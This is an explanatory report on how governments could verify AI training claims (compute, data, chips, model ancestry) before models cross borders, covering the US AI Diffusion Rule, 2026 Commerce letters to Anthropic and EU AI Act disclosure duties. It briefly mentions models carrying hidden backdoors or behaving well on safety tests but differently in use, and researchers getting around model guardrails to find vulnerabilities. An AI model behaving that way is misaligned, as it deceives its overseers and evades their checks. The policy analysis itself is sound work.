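# Verifying how an AI model was trained before it may cross a border

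## What a training run is and what a government could ask to have proved

Training verification means checking a developer's claims about which data, chips and earlier models it used to make an AI model, and how much computing the training took. It differs from evaluation, which tests what the finished model can do. A government could refuse to let a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, enter or leave its territory until the developer had proved a stated fact about the training. Rules in the United States, the European Union and China have each included part of such a requirement. In the technical literature, the developer making the claim is called the prover, and the authority or outside party checking it is called the verifier.

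A model is a file of billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads software. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that a developer can hide a backdoor in those numbers, or train a model to do well on safety tests and behave differently in use. An authority that knew exactly what went into the training would be harder to fool in either way, though testing the finished model would be simpler and may be enough for many purposes.

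### From raw text to a file of weights

To build a frontier model, a developer first gathers text, code and often images, much of it from the internet, then filters the collection and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The largest collections contain dozens of trillions of tokens.

Pre-training comes next and has usually taken most of the computing. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, with roughly random values. A program feeds it text, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. They put a full run at two to six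 months. They estimate that developers typically settle the architecture one to three months before the run and commit the chips in the last two weeks before it, so an authority can ask for a computing figure before there is any model to test.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into a usable product by training it further on example answers, on human preferences between answers, or on problems where a program can score the attempt. This stage used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one part of it, supervised fine-tuning, used about 1% of the pre-training compute for Meta's model, but they cite a figure of roughly 20% of the whole budget for post-training R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that capability improvements increasingly come from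 post-training. A border condition that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the last one is the model. Anyone who has that file can copy it, run it or train it further, but the file does not list the training data. An inspector cannot settle a dispute by repeating the run, because the same code and data can produce different weights the second time, and repeating a frontier run would cost about as much as the original.

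### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models a short formula gives it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses to process a given token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of two steps. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 2N operations. The backward pass works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as many, 4N. The active count matters because mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token.

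The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. In their example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens needed about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues compared that figure with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 and found a gap of only about 6%. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its heavier duties at 10^25 FLOP, and a US rule on exported weights set its threshold at 10^26. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to an estimate in the International AI Safety Report, which is covered in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

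The formula counts only the computation in the final model's passes over its training tokens. It omits the extra computation required by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, even though that computation grows with the length of the text. It also excludes computation used for generating synthetic training data, teacher models, auxiliary models that grade answers, and experiments the developer discarded.

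Which of these should count is a legal choice that can change the total a great deal. The European Commission includes the computing used to generate synthetic data that is not public, even for discarded samples, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count all 100. It excludes the training of the parent model in distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, the Commission includes the computing used to produce those weights. Erben and colleagues would treat some of these cases differently. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, the total is at least 10^26 FLOP on the Commission's approach, while Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP. The same model could therefore be above a threshold under one approach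 and below it under the other.

The developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which at half of peak speed gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A cloud company could supply much of this information without seeing the model's design, whereas the 6ND estimate depends on details that developers keep secret. Comparing the two estimates is an easy but rough check. They can differ by a factor of two for innocent reasons, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of misreporting only if it exceeded a factor of about ten.

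### Four kinds of property, and the trouble with "not"

Compute is the easiest fact about training to write into a rule, but a government could ask about three others as well.

Data inputs are the texts, images and other material in the training set. Copyright is the most familiar reason for a government to check them, since a country may not want to admit a model trained on its authors' work without their permission.

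Governments care about training compute mainly because it roughly predicts a model's capability. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so predictions based on compute go out of date. But few other measures are available before the model exists.

The hardware a model was trained on matters to any state that restricts chip sales. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes high-end AI chips under US export control as easy to smuggle, with no current way to know where a chip is or who owns it after export. A state with such controls might want to refuse entry to models trained on smuggled chips.

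A model's ancestry is the set of earlier models whose weights or outputs were used to make it. Ancestry matters partly because the accounting rules above may not count the parent model's training in distillation. A developer could then report a modest compute figure for a model that owes much of its ability to a far larger one. A government that pays for a national model may also want to know that it is not a renamed foreign model.

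Claims about any of these can be positive or negative.

| Property | A positive claim | A negative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Data inputs | The developer trained on this licensed archive | The developer trained on no pirated books |
| Training compute | The run took at least 10^24 FLOP | The run took no more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware used | These chips did the training | No smuggled chip took part |
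| Model ancestry | The weights began as this open model | The developer used no other model's weights or outputs |

A prover can support a positive claim by producing the thing in question and linking it to the model's weights, but a negative claim needs a complete account of the training, and its completeness is hard to check. Reuel and colleagues point out that a developer can show an inspector a dataset free of harmful or copyrighted material and then train on a different one. The best-known protocol for proving which data went into a model, by Choi and colleagues, is also poor at detecting small additions, such as the few examples needed to plant a backdoor.

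One proposed remedy is compute accounting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design, FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof guard processor beside each AI chip records the chip's work. If the declared training accounts for everything in the record, those chips were not used for a hidden run.

According to the 6ND formula, adding a billion tokens of forbidden text, the length of several thousand books, to the training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than 0.01% of the run's compute, and the Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. Compute accounting with anything like that margin of error could expose a large secret run but not a small secret dataset.

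This may explain an apparent disagreement among experts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the provenance of training data among what verifiers can check now or in the near future, while Reuel and colleagues class the verification of training data as an open problem. Showing where a declared dataset came from is probably feasible, but showing that no other data was used is much harder. Most of the assurances a border authority would want (no stolen data, no smuggled chips, no compute above the limit) are also claims that something did not happen.

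### How a model crosses a border

A model can reach another country by remote access, transfer of the weights or publication, and the authorities on each side of the border have very different powers in the three cases.

With remote access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and foreign users send queries over the internet. If the servers are in the exporting country, its authority can order the provider to cut off foreign customers at any time, provided its law treats remote use as an export. The importing authority can block the service or fine the provider, and it has some leverage because the provider wants the customers. The EU, for instance, requires model providers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it before they enter the market. But because the importing authority never holds the weights, it can test the model only through queries, and it cannot easily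 tell whether the model behind the service today is the one an auditor examined last month.

In a transfer of weights, the exporter sends the file to a particular recipient abroad, such as a company that will run the model in its own data centre. The exporting authority's only good chance to control the transfer is before the file leaves, when it can require a licence. Afterwards it depends on the recipient's promises. The importing authority has jurisdiction over the recipient and can get a copy of the file to examine if it insists.

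Once a model's weights are published online, anyone can download them. An exporting authority must act before the upload, because there is no named recipient to license and no way to recall the copies. The importing authority can study the file as closely as it likes, but it may lack a prover. A foreign developer who has given the model away may have no office or sales in the country and no reason to answer questions. In that case, the authority's practical targets are the local companies that host or build on the model.

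### Ways to check a claim

The simplest method is to require the developer to declare the facts and to penalize false or missing declarations. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Aguirre and Millet object that such rules rely on trusting the developer, without technical evidence to support the declaration. Whistleblower protection helps a little, since employees may know when a declaration is false.

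A verifier can instead run tests on the finished model. Membership inference, for example, is a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data, and unusually strong benchmark scores can suggest that a developer has understated its compute. Such tests may need no cooperation from the developer, but they provide only probabilistic evidence.

Records or proofs made during training tie the weights to the process that produced them. The developer might log checkpoints and the order of the data so that a verifier can replay parts of the run, have the hardware sign a statement of what it processed, or supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation took place as claimed without revealing its inputs. Aguirre and Millet's demonstration uses a security chip found in most servers to bind data, code and compute to the resulting weights. It works only for fine-tuning,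 and no third party had audited it when they published it. A developer who did not keep such records during training cannot produce them later for a border authority.

The last method is to monitor chips and data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers chip tracking and on-site inspection, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world. Monitoring can reveal an undeclared training run, which studying a developer's own records cannot. But an importing state would struggle to use this method alone. Erben and colleagues note that around 75% of data centres lie outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help or a way to enforce its law abroad.

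Any rule or proposal has to settle which property must be proved, who must prove it, who checks the proof, and what happens if the developer cannot supply it. The last question often determines how strict the rule is. For many negative claims, a state that refused entry whenever proof was missing would refuse every frontier model. The EU is more lenient with older models. If information about the training data no longer exists, the Commission does not require retraining, but the provider must disclose and justify the gap.

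## The United States: licensing exported model weights by training compute

In January 2025 the US government adopted a rule that would have required developers to get a licence before sending a model's weights abroad if training the model had taken enough computing power. The rule is the clearest example of an export condition tied to a training run, although the government stopped enforcing it before anyone had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers most American export controls, named it the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, but it is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of it concerned chips, but BIS (2025) also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

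### How export law applies to weights and training data

Under export controls, a government lists items by technical description and requires a licence to export anything that fits. Software and technical information are mostly listed in connection with a controlled product. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that governments control information as "technology" when it is required for a listed product to reach the performance for which it is controlled. They control software that is specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using such a product.

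These tests suit general-purpose models poorly. A model built to steer one type of missile might count as specially designed, but a model that could help with missile guidance and many other tasks probably would not. Training data raises the same difficulty. Brockmann argues that raw data is not inherently enabling, but that labelling and structuring it for a purpose shows some intent. A curated set of radar images for a targeting system is therefore more likely to need a licence than a copy of the public web. Information in the public domain is also generally exempt.

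Governments also have catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items bound for a weapons programme or a military user in an embargoed country. These controls depend on the customer and the intended use, so the exporter of a general-purpose model could usually ignore how much computing was used to train it. BIS changed this by adding the weights of large models to its list of controlled items.

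### What control number 4E091 covered

The new control list entry, 4E091, covered closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, that total included later training such as fine-tuning, and the entry did not necessarily cover the model's architecture or other code. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the description but expected the most advanced models to meet it soon.

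The licence requirement applied to every destination, and the exceptions depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted companies based in 18 favoured places: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members. These companies could also keep the weights in most other countries, in data centres that met security standards. By default, BIS would refuse licences for companies headquartered anywhere else, whether in Poland, India or China. Those companies could still use the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on access through applications and programming interfaces.

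Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best published one. BIS defined the second exemption by compute, so 4E091 did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Presumably BIS saw little point in licensing models worse than one anyone could download. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and nobody could match it with fewer, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a licence. The text did not limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing its weights.

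The exemption's wording worked poorly when published models were trained efficiently. If the best published model needed only 5 × 10^24 operations, then on a literal reading the exemption covered only closed models trained with fewer than 5 × 10^24, which were already far below the main threshold. A closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence, even if it did worse than the published model on every benchmark. BIS might have read the exemption more generously, but it never had to decide a case.

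The treatment of fine-tuning depended on where the weights came from. A company that built a closed model on published weights could add up to 10^25 operations, or 10% of the training operations if that was more, without bringing the result under control. This allowance mattered only for very large published models. A company could have added about 6 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), before the total reached the main threshold. If the published model had been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the exporter would have needed the allowance, and could have claimed it only by knowing which weights its own model started from.

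BIS also claimed authority over models that had never been in the United States. If a developer trained a large enough model abroad in a data centre built around American-controlled AI chips, the weights came under the same control, as did later fine-tuned or compressed versions. A French developer using Nvidia chips in France would have needed an American licence to send such weights to a Brazilian company, and BIS would by default have refused it.

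Compute, ancestry and hardware could therefore all affect whether a model needed a licence. The contents of the training data could not.

### A model near the threshold

Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. The 6ND formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 4% below the threshold. If the developer then uses 5 × 10^24 operations for post-training, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 and the weights need a licence.

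Other choices could also change whether the model exceeds the threshold. A detailed count 6% above the simple formula, like the one for Llama 3.1 405B, would put the model over on pre-training alone. A developer who expected to exceed the threshold could stop pre-training one trillion tokens earlier, which would hardly change the model.

| Computation in the total | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
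| Pre-training on 40 trillion tokens, simple formula | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, with post-training | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Pre-training only, if a detailed count adds 6% | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Pre-training on 39 trillion tokens, with post-training | 9.86 × 10^25 | No |

Public sources might not show whether the model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a widely used database of models, records fine-tuning compute and training compute in separate columns. Its training-compute figure for this model could therefore be below the threshold even though the total under the American rule was above it.

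Most models would be further from the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and Meta used 15.6 trillion. But a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to finish just under it, so borderline cases would probably be more common than they would be by chance.

### Who would have checked the number

The exporter itself would have added up the model's training operations, compared the total with the threshold and decided whether any exemption applied. If it concluded that 4E091 did not cover the model, it could have sent the file abroad without asking anyone. A developer in doubt could have submitted a classification request to confirm that the model was weaker than the best published one, but BIS's general regulations make such requests optional.

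Even above the threshold, an export to a favoured country involved little checking. BIS required certificates and reports under this exception only for chips, so an American developer sending weights to an eligible British company did not have to file a certificate.

BIS set much stricter rules for storing the weights than for counting the operations used in training. A company from a favoured country that wanted to keep the weights in a data centre elsewhere had to meet federal cybersecurity standards and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. The server core could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. BIS would have accepted the developer's own count of operations without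 requiring a record that an inspector could replay, a signed statement from the hardware or an outside audit.

Cloud companies might have provided some independent evidence. BIS warned them to take care when helping to train a covered model for a customer from outside the favoured countries. They were to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A cloud company's rental records would have allowed a rough estimate of compute, but a developer with its own data centre had no outside company keeping such records. Hardware estimates are also far too rough to settle a dispute over about 5%, as in the example.

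BIS would have depended mainly on records and the threat of penalties. Brockmann notes that authorities have trouble detecting transfers of software and technology, and need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. The threat might have been enough for a large American developer, which would have had a great deal to lose and many employees who knew the real compute figure. It is harder to see how BIS would have checked a foreign developer that trained on its own chips abroad and had no business in the United States.

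### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with the rule. Shortly before that date, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

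The formal notice did not come for a year and a half. BIS sent a draft replacement rule for White House review in February 2026, but it was withdrawn in March. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule and that the administration should have submitted it to Congress. The finding did not restart enforcement. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, no official document had removed 4E091 from the regulations, and Commerce could start enforcing it again without notice.

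BIS finally included the rescission in a new rule on chips in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the rule to 15 November, and a later article in the National Law Review says BIS posted it on the 16th. The rule takes effect only when it is published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. That had not happened by 18 November, when WilmerHale wrote, so 4E091 was still formally in force on that day.

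The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, so models reached the control's threshold only while BIS was declining to enforce it. The control left no record of how developers would have counted operations or how BIS would have handled a disputed figure.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

The Commerce Department used a different method to restrict particular models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released days earlier. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

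The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, cites public reports that an American company had raised concerns with senior officials. Researchers had found a way around the models' guardrails and could use the models to discover unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone.

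Commerce relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a BIS regulation that lets the agency tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a requirement covering every foreign person worldwide. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce exceeded its authority.

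Accounts of when access returned differ because the two models came back at different times. On 26 June Lutnick issued a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, which returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The interruption to Fable 5 lasted 19 days, which the National Law Review's July article rounds to three weeks. When that article appeared, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions.

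Neither letter is public, but nothing in the accounts of them suggests that Commerce asked about training compute, training data or chips. Proof of any of these would have been little help, since the complaint concerned what people could do with the finished models. Anthropic could respond to that complaint by adding safeguards after training, but no later change can bring a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train below a 10^26 threshold.

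Commerce named the models, so it did not have to measure anything. This approach is less predictable for developers than a compute threshold, because they can calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10^26 operations but cannot predict whether the Commerce Secretary will write to them the week after release.

### Controls on the chips

Commerce also issued two chip rules in 2026 that affect training. In January it began to consider exports to China of H200-class chips, a powerful generation of Nvidia processors, case by case and subject to nine certifications. Under one of these, cloud companies that receive the chips must commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. This restricts weights according to the hardware used in training, as 4E091 did for models trained abroad. But a weights file does not reliably show which chips it was trained on. To detect a breach, an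 investigator would need the cloud company's records of who used which chips, and probably some evidence from the customer too.

The November rule applies at an earlier stage. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12 million, summed over all the chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to the National Law Review's November article, 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit.

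The limit of 12 million TPP is very low by the standards of frontier training. It equals about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Running at half of peak speed, chips with that capacity would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, so they would need more than eight years to train a model that met the 4E091 threshold. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule let a single customer buy each year without a licence.

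BIS wants evidence about customers. A chip seller must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This is stricter about missing evidence than anything in 4E091, which let exporters classify their own models and proceed. However, the seller does not have to find out what anyone trains, and the rule does not apply to models that already exist or to chips in American data centres, even when a Chinese company rents them.

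The licence requirement has an exception for data centres that provide the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. To use the exception, the exporter needs to be confident that nobody is using the chips for anything else, and WilmerHale's account includes no technical means of confirming this.

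WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate remote access to chips. BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority, but Congress has not passed it. Mayer Brown had cited the same bill as a reason to doubt the June letters.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

BIS had a reasonable case for using compute as the trigger in 4E091. It argued that the most advanced models need large clusters of advanced chips, and that leading developers were increasing the computing power and data used for their largest models several-fold each year. A high threshold would therefore cover the most advanced models and exclude the vast majority of AI technology. Compute is also hard to disguise by changing the model's behaviour, because training a model to hide an ability during a test would add to the operation count.

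Training compute can be estimated before a model exists, but this advantage matters less for export licensing than for domestic regulation, because an export licence concerns finished weights, which the exporter or BIS could test. BIS partly accepted this point when it wrote benchmarks into the exemption for models weaker than the best published one. Testing would lead to disputes about which benchmarks to use and how hard the tester had tried, but these would at least concern what the model can do.

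Critics object that compute is a poor measure of risk. Governor Gavin Newsom of California argued similarly in September 2024, when he vetoed an AI safety bill that used cost and compute to decide which models to cover. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. In the case of the June letters, officials worried about a way around the guardrails, which can differ greatly between two models trained with the same compute.

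In justifying the rule, BIS warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could lower the barriers to developing weapons. But such a model can be small. Training one with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of this data would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 4E091 threshold, so that entry would not have required a licence to export its weights.

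The objection is less damaging for models above the threshold. Exceeding it meant only that the exporter needed a licence or an exception, and BIS planned to judge applications by the destination, the recipient's security and either the compute or the model's performance. The exporter of a harmless large model would have had to do some paperwork and might have been refused without good reason. Nobody would have reviewed a model below the threshold, so a dangerous small one would have passed unnoticed.

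BIS could have narrowed this gap by setting a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological or chemical data. It would then have had to verify the data as well as the compute, and many developers of small models would have had to show how little of that data they had used.

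## The European Union: disclosing training data and compute to enter the market

The European Union already requires developers to disclose information about both compute and training data. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, meaning a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The disclosure duties are the same whether the model was trained in Texas or Paris, but a company that stays out of the EU generally has to disclose nothing. The duties therefore work as an import condition, although the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops and offers a model, can release it without prior approval and answer questions afterwards.

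### What counts as entering the market

The Act covers remote access, transfers of weights and publication. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text, speech, images or video. The small model in the Commission's example, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would be just below that threshold.

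A foreign developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. It would have to describe a training run it had no part in, and would probably depend on whatever the original developer had published.

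Models that a company uses only in-house are a harder case, because the company offers nobody in Europe access to them and a border authority would have little to stop. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may still apply to such models. The paper discusses the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI found that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

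Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The representative does not have to examine the training data or recount the compute. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model is in the Act's highest risk class, so the EU may have nobody local to question about a smaller foreign open model.

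### The 10^25 threshold

Article 51 creates that highest class, general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The American licensing threshold is ten times higher. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the European threshold. Providers in this class must evaluate their models for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

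Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate total training compute before they start a large pre-training run. The Commission could therefore learn of a model months before anyone can use it, while the American rule gave BIS no comparable warning.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and so subject it to the heavier duties, using criteria that include its parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

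The guidelines let the provider estimate compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture, as long as it documents its assumptions. They accept an error of 30%, which could matter near the threshold. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, so the model could be over the threshold even though the estimate was as accurate as the Commission asks. A provider that wanted to avoid the heavier duties would also have some room to choose the method that gave the lower estimate. This matters little for the most advanced models, which are far over the threshold.

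### When somebody else modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, the company would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold, far more than ordinary fine-tuning involves.

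The company often will not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company whose modification exceeds the applicable limit generally has to document only that modification, including the new training data.

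This spares thousands of small companies from writing reports about models they barely changed. It also lets a European company take a poorly documented foreign model, fine-tune it cheaply and sell the result without having to account for how the original was trained, which remains the original developer's duty.

### What providers must publish about their data

Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers below the systemic-risk class need only the copyright policy and the summary. The technical documentation covers training compute, training time, where the data came from and how the developer filtered it. The provider shows this documentation to the AI Office on request but does not have to publish it.

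The public summary must follow a template that the European Commission released on 24 July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the Act's compromise between openness and secrecy, under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope" rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets.

The template begins with the model's name, its release date and any earlier model it was built from. The provider then states roughly how much data it used, which for text means choosing one of three bands: below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP at the bottom of the middle band and 2.4 × 10^25 at the top. An outsider who knew the parameter count therefore still could not tell from the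 band whether the model was above the systemic-risk threshold.

The longest part of the form is about sources, and the detail varies a great deal between them:

- **Public datasets.** The provider names the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for that type of content, and describes the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data.** The provider says whether it has commercial licences and for which types of content. It need not name the publishers.
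- **Scraped websites.** The provider identifies its crawlers, the software that collected the pages, and says when they ran. It also lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data.** The provider says whether it trained on its customers' interactions with its products.
- **Synthetic data.** The provider names the available models that generated it and gives some information about any unreleased ones.

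The form ends with questions about how the provider respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers may add more information in every part.

These cut-offs leave out a lot of material. A developer that used public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens would have to name only those with more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of a million pirated books would probably be smaller than that. A small website would not usually appear in the list of domains either, even if the developer had copied every page. But the list is useful to large publishers, who can compare it with their own records of crawler visits.

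The EU's question about synthetic data is one of the few that any government asks about distillation. A provider that trained on a competitor's outputs would have to name the competitor's model or file a false summary. The summary may therefore reveal a dependence on another company's model that the compute figure does not show.

### How complete the published summaries are

The few summaries that researchers have graded were mostly good. For *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built a framework to judge whether a summary meets the Act's standard. They found five summaries to assess, largely from open-source developers, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. The Swiss model Apertus got top marks throughout, and Hugging Face's SmolLM also passed clearly.

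Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. They argue that if small research teams can fill in the form, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing as regards the work of compiling the summary. However, a large company has more reason to worry about lawsuits and about competitors learning its sources, and a bigger budget does not reduce those risks.

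Five summaries are too few to say much about the industry, and developers who publish early probably have the least to hide. The grades also measure the quality of the disclosure, so a developer could get top marks for a clear and detailed list that left out a dataset.

Some missing summaries were not yet breaches, because providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duty has applied to newer models from their release, but the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring it in the duty's first year.

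### The requests of August 2026

That year the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which it described as its first tool of choice. The results on training data were evidently disappointing. In March 2026 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that an official wanted providers to be more proactive.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Within the month, it used them to send some developers of the most advanced models questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and to ask more than 30 companies how they were complying with the copyright rules. According to MLex, the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and the Commission did not name them.

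Published accounts date the requests to either 24 or 29 August. Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is in a good position to know because his firm represents model providers before the AI Office. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, since Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had made its demands that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

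The accounts also differ on who received the copyright questions. The Mondaq article describes companies that had both published no detailed summary and stayed out of the informal dialogues. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had either not published the form or not answered informal questions about copyright. If she was right, some of the 30 may have already published a summary.

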